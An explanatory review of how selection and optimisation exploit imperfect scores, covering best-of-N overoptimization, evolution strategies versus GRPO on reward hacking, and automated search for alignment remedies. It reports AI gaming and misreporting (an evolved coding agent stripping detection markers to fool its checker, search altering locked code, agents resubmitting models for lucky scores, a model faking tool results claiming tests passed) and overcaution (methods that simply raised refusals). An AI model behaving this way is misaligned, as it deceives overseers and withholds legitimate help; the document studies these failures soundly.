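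With still more variants, several would have the bug and the best of them would win, so quality would partly recover. It would not recover if there were always a rarer and larger error to find. That can happen when errors have a heavy tail, which means the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where a developer accepts only scores above a threshold and keeps raising it. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, the expected quality of the accepted variants returns to that of a variant chosen at random. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

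Heavy-tailed scoring errors also undermine a KL penalty on drift from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and that answer is mistakenly scored at 100,000. A new model that gives the answer once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 100, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.006 nats, so the penalty is tiny. The model's other answers need not improve.

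Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are trained to score answers as people would. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 answers written by a chat model, but were harder to classify on random strings of tokens. The roughly normal scores are mildly reassuring, but the test measured the scores rather than the errors in them. The theorems about threshold selection also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. They add that a reward with an upper limit rules out heavy tails. A score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has such a limit, although a model can still exploit it.

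### Choosing the best of many answers

Researchers have measured these effects most thoroughly in best-of-N sampling, where one unchanged model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The strength of this selection has a simple formula. Replace each answer's score with u, the share of the model's possible answers that score lower. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its probability density is N·u^(N−1), and the average of ln u is −1/N. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore

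ln N + (N − 1)(−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 0.19 nats for two answers, 1.4 for ten and 5.9 for 1,000. The formula assumes that no two answers tie, and its result can be far too high when a model has few possible answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N is. Later work, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), treats the formula as an upper bound. When a developer selects among variants of the weights, the formula measures how strong the selection is, but not how far the variants are from the parent.

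In 2022, Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models to measure what happens as N grows. Human judgements were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with six billion weights stood in for people. It compared pairs of answers, and its choices served as training data for smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. The researchers then picked answers by the proxy's score and checked their gold score. As N rose, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. It followed the curve

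gold score = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = a/2b. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this form of curve using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

More training data for the proxy gave higher gold scores and less over-selection. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Independent normal errors in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls after its peak, since they only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving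 longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

### What later work adds

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that with an imperfect proxy score, best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. They also state a theorem that the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as N grows. The theorem is too general as stated. If the only good answers were those between the 40th and 70th percentiles of the proxy score and those in its top hundredth of a percent, the chosen answer's quality would rise slightly, fall and rise again as N grew. If quality rises and then falls as the proxy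 score increases, the chosen answer's quality can change direction only once.

In recent experiments the fall can be steep. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, let Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 answers per question and chose among them with a public reward model. They then added a penalty for unusual answers. To measure how unusual an answer was, they trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations, and used its prediction error. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best value of N and then at N = 512:

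| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall, even on BBH-Hard, although the network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. But picking the most typical answer, without scoring quality, beat the reward model on all three tests and the combination on two of them. This reward model was evidently a poor guide on those tests, so a better one might benefit less from the penalty.

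Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method at producing answers that win pairwise comparisons, under mild conditions on the model and the score. An N that is too large still harms performance.

The best N depends on how much data stands behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in a simplified model the gain in true quality cannot exceed roughly

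σ√(2 · min{K, ln(pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the answers, K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. For 1,000 answers, K is 5.9, so the limit is about 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.24 from selecting with a perfect score. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further selection cannot help.

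They tested how the gain depends on M with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, choosing among as many as 8,192 answers. The best achievable gold score grew in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, but both grow very slowly. Under √(ln M), if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

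### Designing the criterion

Developers can change what selection favours without changing the tasks, for example by changing how they combine the scores. Suppose variant A scores 0.9 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth, and variant B scores 0.8 on all ten. A has the higher average, 0.81, but B wins if the criterion is the lowest score.

Outliers have less influence on an ES update when scores are converted to ranks than when they are converted to z-scores. Suppose one variant in a population of 30 exploits a bug and scores far above the others, which are nearly equal. Its perturbation gets half of the total weight in the update with z-scores, but about 6% with evenly spaced ranks. Ranks limit how far a single exploit can move the parent, but they also limit the influence of a real breakthrough. The choice between them makes no difference when the developer just keeps the best variant, because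 the same variant comes first either way.

Softer selection also limits the damage from bad scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a method that picks answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In one common form, each answer's probability is proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 1, an answer that scores one point more than the only other answer has a 73% chance of being picked. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that an intermediate λ works best when the score is imperfect. Khalaf and colleagues simulated a proxy score that was inaccurate only for the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer.

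When a developer adds several scores together, the score that varies most among the variants has the most influence on which are selected. If the standard deviation is 1 point for accuracy and 3 points for politeness, politeness accounts for 90% of the variance in the total, however important accuracy is. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation fixes this but amplifies any score whose variation is mostly luck. The developer can also set a minimum for one score and select on the other, or keep a Pareto front, as GEPA does for prompts.

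A penalty for drift affects selection only if it differs between variants. In ES, all the variants are almost equally far from the parent in weight space, so penalising that distance would do almost nothing. The penalty has to measure change in behaviour, for example with KL divergence. Even then, it may only slow the process. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping earlier, since the gold score at any given KL divergence was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

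Testing on new questions exposes variants that won by luck or by memorising answers. Exposing variants that exploit the scoring method requires a test with a different scoring method, such as human graders. If a developer then picks the variant that does best on that test, the test becomes part of the selection criterion.

Finally, the developer can stop selecting before quality falls. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm finds the stopping point from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. It needs the true scores only once, so an expensive but reliable judge can provide them.

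### A score that relates two answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* shows how much freedom developers have in choosing a criterion. The goal was a model that can tell whether it knows something. The researchers asked each variant trivia questions in two separate conversations. One asked for the answer. The other asked only whether the variant knew the answer, to which it had to reply "Yes" or "No". The score for each question was

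R = C + A,

where C is 1 if the answer was correct, and A is 1 if the "Yes" or "No" matched whether it was correct. A correct answer with "Yes" therefore earned 2 points, a wrong answer with "Yes" earned 0, and any answer with "No" earned 1. ES used 32 variants, 256 questions per variant and 750 rounds.

The researchers also tried each half of the score alone on a model with 1.5 billion weights. With only C, accuracy rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%, and self-knowledge hardly changed. With only A, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question, which made its own failure easy to predict. A smaller learning rate prevented this collapse, but accuracy still fell to 35.7%. Accuracy was 41.9% with the combined score, which removes the incentive to give wrong answers because a wrong answer can never earn more than 1 point.

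The match between the two answers is a poor measure of self-knowledge on its own, since a model that gets 90% of questions right can match 90% of the time by always saying "Yes". The researchers therefore evaluated the models with d′, which compares how often a model says "Yes" when its answer is right and when it is wrong. It converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. A d′ of 0 means that "Yes" carries no information, and 1 is moderate. These are the results on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions:

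| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4 | 60.7 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5 | 55.6 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7 | 55.6 |

According to the paper, before training, the three-billion-weight Qwen model said "Yes" to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, it said "Yes" to about 71% and 31%, respectively. Its accuracy also rose by 15.5 points, probably because training changed how it answered, since scores alone can teach a model very few new facts.

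GRPO reached a d′ of 0.70 on the smallest model and 0.87 on the three-billion-weight model, so ES is not the only way to train this ability. On the smallest model, GRPO took 16 hours, compared with less than 4 for ES. But the researchers sampled only four answers per question for GRPO and tuned only its KL penalty, so better settings might narrow the gap.

Other tests suggest that the models learned something more general than a habit tied to the training prompts. When a single new prompt allowed the three-billion-weight model to say "I don't know", its choice to answer or decline matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. The researchers also taught the smallest model invented facts and then trained its self-knowledge on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and it still answered about half of those questions correctly. When the researchers used PPO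 or GRPO instead, the model forgot almost all of the invented facts. ES preserved knowledge not targeted by the training better than reinforcement learning did here, the reverse of what happened when researchers trained a model on four tasks in a row.

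## Whether evolution strategies resist reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies (ES) are less prone to it than reinforcement learning. Their employer, Cognizant, makes a stronger claim in *Evolution Strategies vs Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which lists "no observable reward hacking" among the strengths of ES. If ES resisted reward hacking in general, it would be a partial exception to the rule that selection favours whatever raises the score. The direct evidence for this resistance comes from a single experiment.

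### Short answers and short nonsense

In this experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly, using two questions and a reward that depended only on length. They ran ES with three perturbation sizes and no KL penalty, and GRPO both without a KL penalty and with ten penalty strengths (β) from 0.01 to 1. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 rounds, with 30 variants per round for ES and 30 answers per question for GRPO. They then sampled 20 answers to each of the eight test questions.

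The table lists the settings whose average reward was above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs. The reward is rescaled so that 1 means the length is perfect and 0 means it is off by 2,000 characters.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence (nats) | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
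| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced a model that replied with a few meaningless symbols instead of words. ES never did, although its rewards were about as high. GRPO's averages in the first two rows exclude the models that hacked.

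GRPO's rewards varied at least four times as much between runs as those of ES, which is the clearest difference between the two methods. The difference in KL divergence is less certain. GRPO's average divergence was about twice that of ES at the two highest rewards, but with four runs each and a large spread, the gap is less than two standard errors.

The difference in hacking also rests on very few cases. A standard deviation requires at least two runs, so at most two of the four runs in each of the first two rows can have hacked, or between two and four of the eight in total. If GRPO with a weak penalty and ES were equally likely to hack, all the hacking among those eight GRPO runs and the table's eight ES runs would still fall on the GRPO side 23% of the time with two cases and 4% of the time with four. Even if none of the 12 ES runs hacked, the true rate for ES could be substantial, because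 a method that hacks in one run out of five has about a 7% chance of not hacking in any of 12 runs.

The experiment also uses a narrow definition of hacking. A short wrong answer would earn the full reward without being nonsense, and the table reports length and divergence but not accuracy. Under GRPO, a modest penalty stopped the nonsense, although Qiu and colleagues note that the right strength probably depends on the task and takes a search to find.

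### Why ES might pass a hack by

One of Qiu and colleagues' two explanations is that ES raises the average score of the models around the parent, whereas reinforcement learning raises the score of a single model. They argue that the models around a hacked model usually score poorly, so ES is unlikely to move towards it.

A model with one weight shows how this could work. Suppose honest behaviour scores 0.6 over a wide range of weights. A hack elsewhere scores 1, but only within σ/4 of one value, and weights just outside that range score 0. If the parent is exactly at that value, only about 20% of its variants fall within the hack's range, so the variants average about 0.2. The variants of a parent in the middle of the honest range average 0.6. ES therefore favours the honest range, while a method that used only the parent's own score would favour the hack.

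The result depends on the width of the hack:

| How far the hack reaches on each side | Average score of the neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 0.20 |
| 0.5σ | 0.38 |
| 0.84σ | 0.60 |
| 1σ | 0.68 |
| 2σ | 0.95 |

Beyond about 0.84σ, the hack has the higher average reward across nearby weights, so ES favours it too. Averaging penalises fragile behaviour, whether or not it is honest. If the honest solution in the example needed precise weights and a sloppy trick worked almost anywhere, ES would favour the trick.

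ES can move towards even a narrow hack if the variants around it score well. Suppose the same spike rises out of the honest range, so that variants that miss it score 0.6 instead of 0. The neighbourhood average at the spike is then about 0.68, higher than anywhere else in that range. In the original example, even the narrow hack would beat the honest range if it scored more than about 3. Scores with an upper limit rule this out, but points in a video game usually have no such limit.

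No one has shown that hacks in language models tend to be narrow. One commenter on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the experiment, doubts that they are, because nothing in the model or the reward function distinguishes hacks from other solutions. Another notes that ES estimates the gradient of the expected reward and would be surprised if it hacked much less than other methods that do the same. Qiu and colleagues say they still lack direct evidence for a related idea, that ES behaves differently because it smooths out a jagged reward.

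There is some reason to expect reward hacks to be broad, meaning that they survive noise in the weights. Gan and Isola's measurements of solution density suggest that noise of this size often leaves a large model's abilities intact. If a bad habit, such as padding answers to please a grader, survives noise as well as arithmetic ability does, averaging reward over nearby weights will hardly penalise it.

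Qiu and colleagues' other explanation concerns how each method finds a hack. GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to produce a strange one. Suppose the original model would answer with a single meaningless symbol once in 10,000 tries. If each round used both questions, GRPO would sample 60,000 answers over 1,000 rounds and would almost certainly produce that symbol. The first such answer could be far shorter than the other 29 in its group and receive an advantage of up to 5.4, which would strongly push the model towards repeating it. An ES variant always picks its most probable token, so the symbol would affect its score only if the perturbation made that symbol the most probable token.

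This second explanation fits the nonsense symbols well and doesn't require hacks to be narrow. But if it is right, evolution strategies protect only against behaviour the model almost never produces. A habit the model already has will show up in the variants' answers from the first round.

### Hacks that are already common

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a hack of this kind in models trained with GRPO against a flawed verifier (a program that accepts or rejects answers). At the start, the verifier accepted 69.5% of one model's answers, but only 30.5% of all its answers were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% and only 2.2% were correct. All five runs showed the same pattern. A second starting model ended with 98.8% accepted and 0.5% correct.

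These were GRPO runs, so they don't test ES directly. But nearly all slightly perturbed variants of such a starting model would probably use the hack to some degree. Those that used it more would score higher, and ES would move the parent towards them. Neither the averaging nor the most-probable-token rule would prevent this.

ES produced a reward hack in the self-knowledge experiment described earlier, where the model learned to reply "I don't know" to everything when the score covered only its predictions about itself. This hack is plausibly broad, since declining to answer takes much less precision than knowing which answers to trust.

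### Exploits in games and programs

Evolutionary search has exploited a score in many cases outside language models. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple form of ES to train networks with 1.7 million weights to play eight Atari games. In one of them, Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and has to complete each level while avoiding enemies. One evolved player stopped trying to finish the level and instead waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for another life, so it repeated this indefinitely.

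Another player found a bug in the game. It completed the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, and the game awarded close to a million points without moving on to the second level. The other two runs of the same method averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

The exploit was fragile to changes in the game, because the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games that started slightly differently. The neighbourhood argument concerns fragility to changes in the weights instead. Chrabaszcz and colleagues draw a similar distinction, noting that ES may produce networks that tolerate noise in their weights but not changes in the game.

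Their version of ES also differs from the one used on language models. In each round it tested 798 variants, kept the 50 with the highest scores, and moved the parent to a weighted average of those 50. The other 748 had no influence, however badly they scored. In the one-weight example, a parent on the narrow hack would have about 158 of its 798 variants there too, enough to fill all 50 places. This method would therefore stay on a hack that plain averaging would move away from.

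Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran Salimans and colleagues' version of ES, which uses every variant's rank. Its best run on Q*bert averaged 12,775 points, so it apparently never exploited the bug. This fits the neighbourhood argument, but each method had only three runs, and the simpler method found the bug in just one.

Exploits like these have a long history in evolutionary computing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories that researchers submitted after a call on the field's mailing lists, including cases in which evolution exposed hidden bugs in their code. The collection shows that the problem is familiar, but because people send in their most striking stories, it can't show how often the problem occurs or whether gradient methods would have done better.

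*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a more recent case in detail. The system evolves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools such as a command line. It keeps an archive of agents, has some of them rewrite their own code, and tests the results. One experiment aimed to stop the model behind the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from making up tool use. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result as ordinary text, for instance reporting that all tests had passed when it had run none.

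To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program label every real tool call with a special marker. If the marker turned up in Claude's own text, Claude was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to two points on each of three tasks, one for the absence of imitations and one for using real tools throughout. Over 150 rounds, agent 96 reached an average of 1.67 by legitimate means. Its lineage had tried fixes such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, so that the checker could no longer find imitations. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents and report that such exploits were more frequent when it was visible.

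*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two similar failures. The researchers were evolving programs meant to save memory by discarding part of the data a language model stores about earlier text. Two of four early runs scored 95.6, the same as with no compression, because their programs left out the step that limits how much to keep and the evaluator didn't check for it. In a later run, the search altered code that was supposed to be locked, so the researchers threw out that result and reported an earlier program.

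In both systems a language model wrote the changes, so they could directly exploit a weakness in the test. Random noise in a model's weights is much less likely to do that. Unlike ES, neither system averages over neighbours. These cases are therefore strong evidence that selection does not resist hacking in general, but only weak evidence about ES on language models.

### Learned reward models

Many developers score answers with a reward model or a judge model, whose mistakes are harder to spot than a row of symbols. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) is the nearest thing to a test of evolutionary search in this setting. It trained Mistral-7B to be helpful and harmless, using a reward model as the score. ESSA reached a higher reward than GRPO, but GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, did not judge its answers to be better overall. GPT-4o rated each model's answers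 as better in 12% of comparisons and called the other 76% ties.

In a second experiment, with a different reward model, answers became 19% longer under ESSA and 15% longer under GRPO. This gives no sign that ESSA resists a drift towards longer answers, though it isn't proof of hacking, since longer answers may be better. ESSA uses CMA-ES to search only a couple of thousand numbers, so these results may not apply to ES on all the weights.

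The ES models' low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment would be only limited reassurance here. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge with 14 billion parameters, both without a KL penalty and with penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting, whereas a coefficient of 0.0167 was enough to stop the nonsense in the conciseness experiment. ES also does not reliably stay close to the original model. In the four-task experiment in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, training on maths with ES changed the model's chemistry answers far more than training with GRPO did.

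As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the conciseness result with a learned reward model or on coding tasks. Cognizant (2026) acknowledges that success in a few controlled settings is not enough, but the wider tests it describes are of reasoning. In their ICML 2026 slides, Qiu and colleagues still list "less tendency to reward hacking" as an advantage, although conciseness is the only behavioural task they present. One task on one model supports only the much smaller claim that, with these settings, ES avoided a rare kind of nonsense that GRPO sometimes produced when its penalty was weak.

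A commenter on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* suggests checking the neighbourhood argument by measuring the reward around models that have already hacked. For the conciseness task, this would mean adding noise with σ = 0.001 to the GRPO models that reply with symbols. If the average reward collapsed, the hack would be narrow, as the argument requires. If the noisy copies still produced symbols and scored well, ES must have avoided the hack for some other reason, such as never coming across it. As a broader test, the post itself proposes running ES in an environment that OpenAI built for studying reward hacking.

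## Selecting models for aligned behaviour

A developer who wants an honest model has to select on a test of honesty, and selection will also favour anything else that raises the test score. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described an extensive experiment with this kind of selection in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. During a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they had AI agents propose ways to train faults out of a model, test each proposal, and build on those that scored best. The agents were selecting among training methods, nearly all of which used gradients to change the model.

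### Ten failures and a search for remedies

Chen and colleagues studied ten failures, each in a small open model that still had plenty of room to improve. For each failure they held back one benchmark that the agents never saw:

| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Benchmark held back |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised by a trick | A different family of tricks |
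| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts to gain an advantage | New games from the same collection |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Stories about two people in new occupations |
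| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | Questions on European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | Choices between reward and ethics in text games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the scores of all the methods so far, then described a new method and wrote the code for it. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark questions or training answers from a stronger model. The method then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the target model, which had between two and seven billion weights. A separate program scored the result and shared it with all five agents. The searches ran for up to 48 hours each and produced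 1,601 methods in total.

Three to five benchmarks determined a method's score. On each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a strong result on one benchmark can't easily make up for a weak result on another. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the average is 45% but the geometric mean is only 26%. A method that brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

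### Why the search needed tests it could not see

Methods selected on a single benchmark barely worked on others. In one experiment, agents used one benchmark to search for ways to reduce prompt injection, and their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other, where the model did worse than before training. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, each using a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but on the tests they had not used, their winning methods changed results by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

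Many of the jailbreak methods only made the model refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the rest. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, yet it would score like a safe model on a benchmark made up entirely of harmful ones.

Selecting on several benchmarks at once worked much better. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the held-back benchmark. The checks for power seeking and privacy were easier to pass than the others because they used new material from a benchmark that the search had already used.

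Chen and colleagues then used the held-back results to choose among the leading methods, which made those results part of the selection criterion. For an independent check, they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model converses with another to elicit bad behaviour. A judge model rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The chosen methods improved on the original model for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

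The audits suggest that the search could have stopped earlier. On deception, the original model was rated 7.5. A mid-ranked method lowered the rating to 5.4 and the winner lowered it to 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with the mid-ranked method and to 2.1 with the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so ratings may still improve slowly near the top of the leaderboard. This pattern is milder than the one Gao and colleagues found in selecting among many answers, where true quality eventually fell.

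### Selection up to the limit

A method also had to preserve the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 GSM8K maths problems and 200 IFEval instructions. They rejected a method if the whole 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay below the original model's interval. With so few questions, a model could lose 11 to 13 points before failing. The IFEval score fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but a fall in all ten probably isn't, so the rule probably allowed some real loss of ability even though it prevented a collapse.

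The agents came even closer to the limit in a second experiment, where they trained two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, to improve on ten kinds of behaviour at once. The score came from Petri audits, and one rule was that the model must not refuse harmless requests more than before. The winning method for each model barely passed this rule. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0. The rejected method did better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Every method that scored between the two failed for the same reason.

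A limit of this kind caps how much the model can refuse, but the pressure towards refusing remains, and a long search will tend to reach the cap. Anything without a limit lacks this protection, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have damaged abilities they did not measure.

### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic gives the example of deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

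In the comparison, the agents also had about 150 scored attempts at each failure, while the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Part of the winner's lead is luck, as with any best-of-N figure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating.

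### Harmful beliefs that pass the test

All these searches lasted a week at most. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, asks what happens when developers keep testing models and building new ones from those that pass. Each model in his simulation is a set of "beliefs" rather than a language model. Each belief has two numbers, a for its effect on the test score and v for its true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if a is positive and v is negative.

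A test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average of a over those beliefs. Suppose a question activates one belief with a = 0.9 and v = −0.5 and another with a = 0.3 and v = 0.6. The score is 0.6, and the total true value, the sum of v, is 0.1. Replacing the second belief with one that has the same a and v as the first would raise the score to 0.9 and lower the total true value to −1.0.

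The chance that a model becomes a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its score and β is the strength of selection. At β = 1, a score 0.1 higher makes a model about 11% more likely to be chosen, and at β = 15 it makes the model about 4.5 times as likely. True value has no influence on the choice except through its correlation with the score, which Eicher calls ρ. If both numbers follow normal distributions centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

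1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 25% for ρ = 0 and still about 10% for ρ = 0.8.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times. When the test carried no information about true value (ρ = 0), deceptive beliefs made up 35% of the final population on average, up from an expected 25% at the start. When the test measured true value perfectly (ρ = 1), there were none at the start or the end. Final test scores were about the same in both cases, so they could not be used to detect the deceptive beliefs. Selection strength mainly changed how quickly the population settled. If no new beliefs are introduced, every later model descends from a few early ones, and any harmful beliefs those early models held can spread to the whole population.

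Next, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups. The benign and deceptive groups had the same average effect on the test score, 0.7, but opposite true values, while the neutral group was close to zero on both. When 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive group, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. Part of this increase probably comes from how beliefs were counted, because a belief from the neutral group also counts as deceptive if its true value is slightly negative. Adding mutation, which swaps in random new beliefs, raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96 under strong selection, but true value remained slightly below zero.

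Eicher then tried several remedies and compared each with a baseline:

- **Changing the questions** to target common deceptive beliefs did not significantly change the test score, and it lowered true value by 0.06.
- **Improving the evaluator**, so that ρ rose over time, reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered the test score by 0.10.
- **Combining both with mutation** reduced the share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.12, with no significant change in the test score.

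In the paper's conclusion, Eicher lists the test score among the improvements from the combination, but the results section shows no significant change in that score. He calls the combined effect a synergy, but he did not test the measures in pairs. Mutation alone had raised the score by 0.15, and this gain may simply have offset the loss from a stricter evaluator.

The exact figures depend on distributions that Eicher chose, and a test cannot separate two groups that he gave the same average score. The simulation adds the effect of inheritance to the general argument about proxies. A harmful trait that passes the test once can spread through all later models, and better scores will not reveal it.

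### AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with deliberate design. In its model, each AI system proposes successors that may have little in common with it. A system's fitness is the amount of computing power people choose to give its successors.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because every system might design a successor slightly worse than itself. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only copy itself. Locked copies preserve each improvement, and the fittest eventually outgrow the rest. If two lines start out equal in size and one grows 10% faster in every generation, it will be nearly 14,000 times as large as the other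 after 100 generations.

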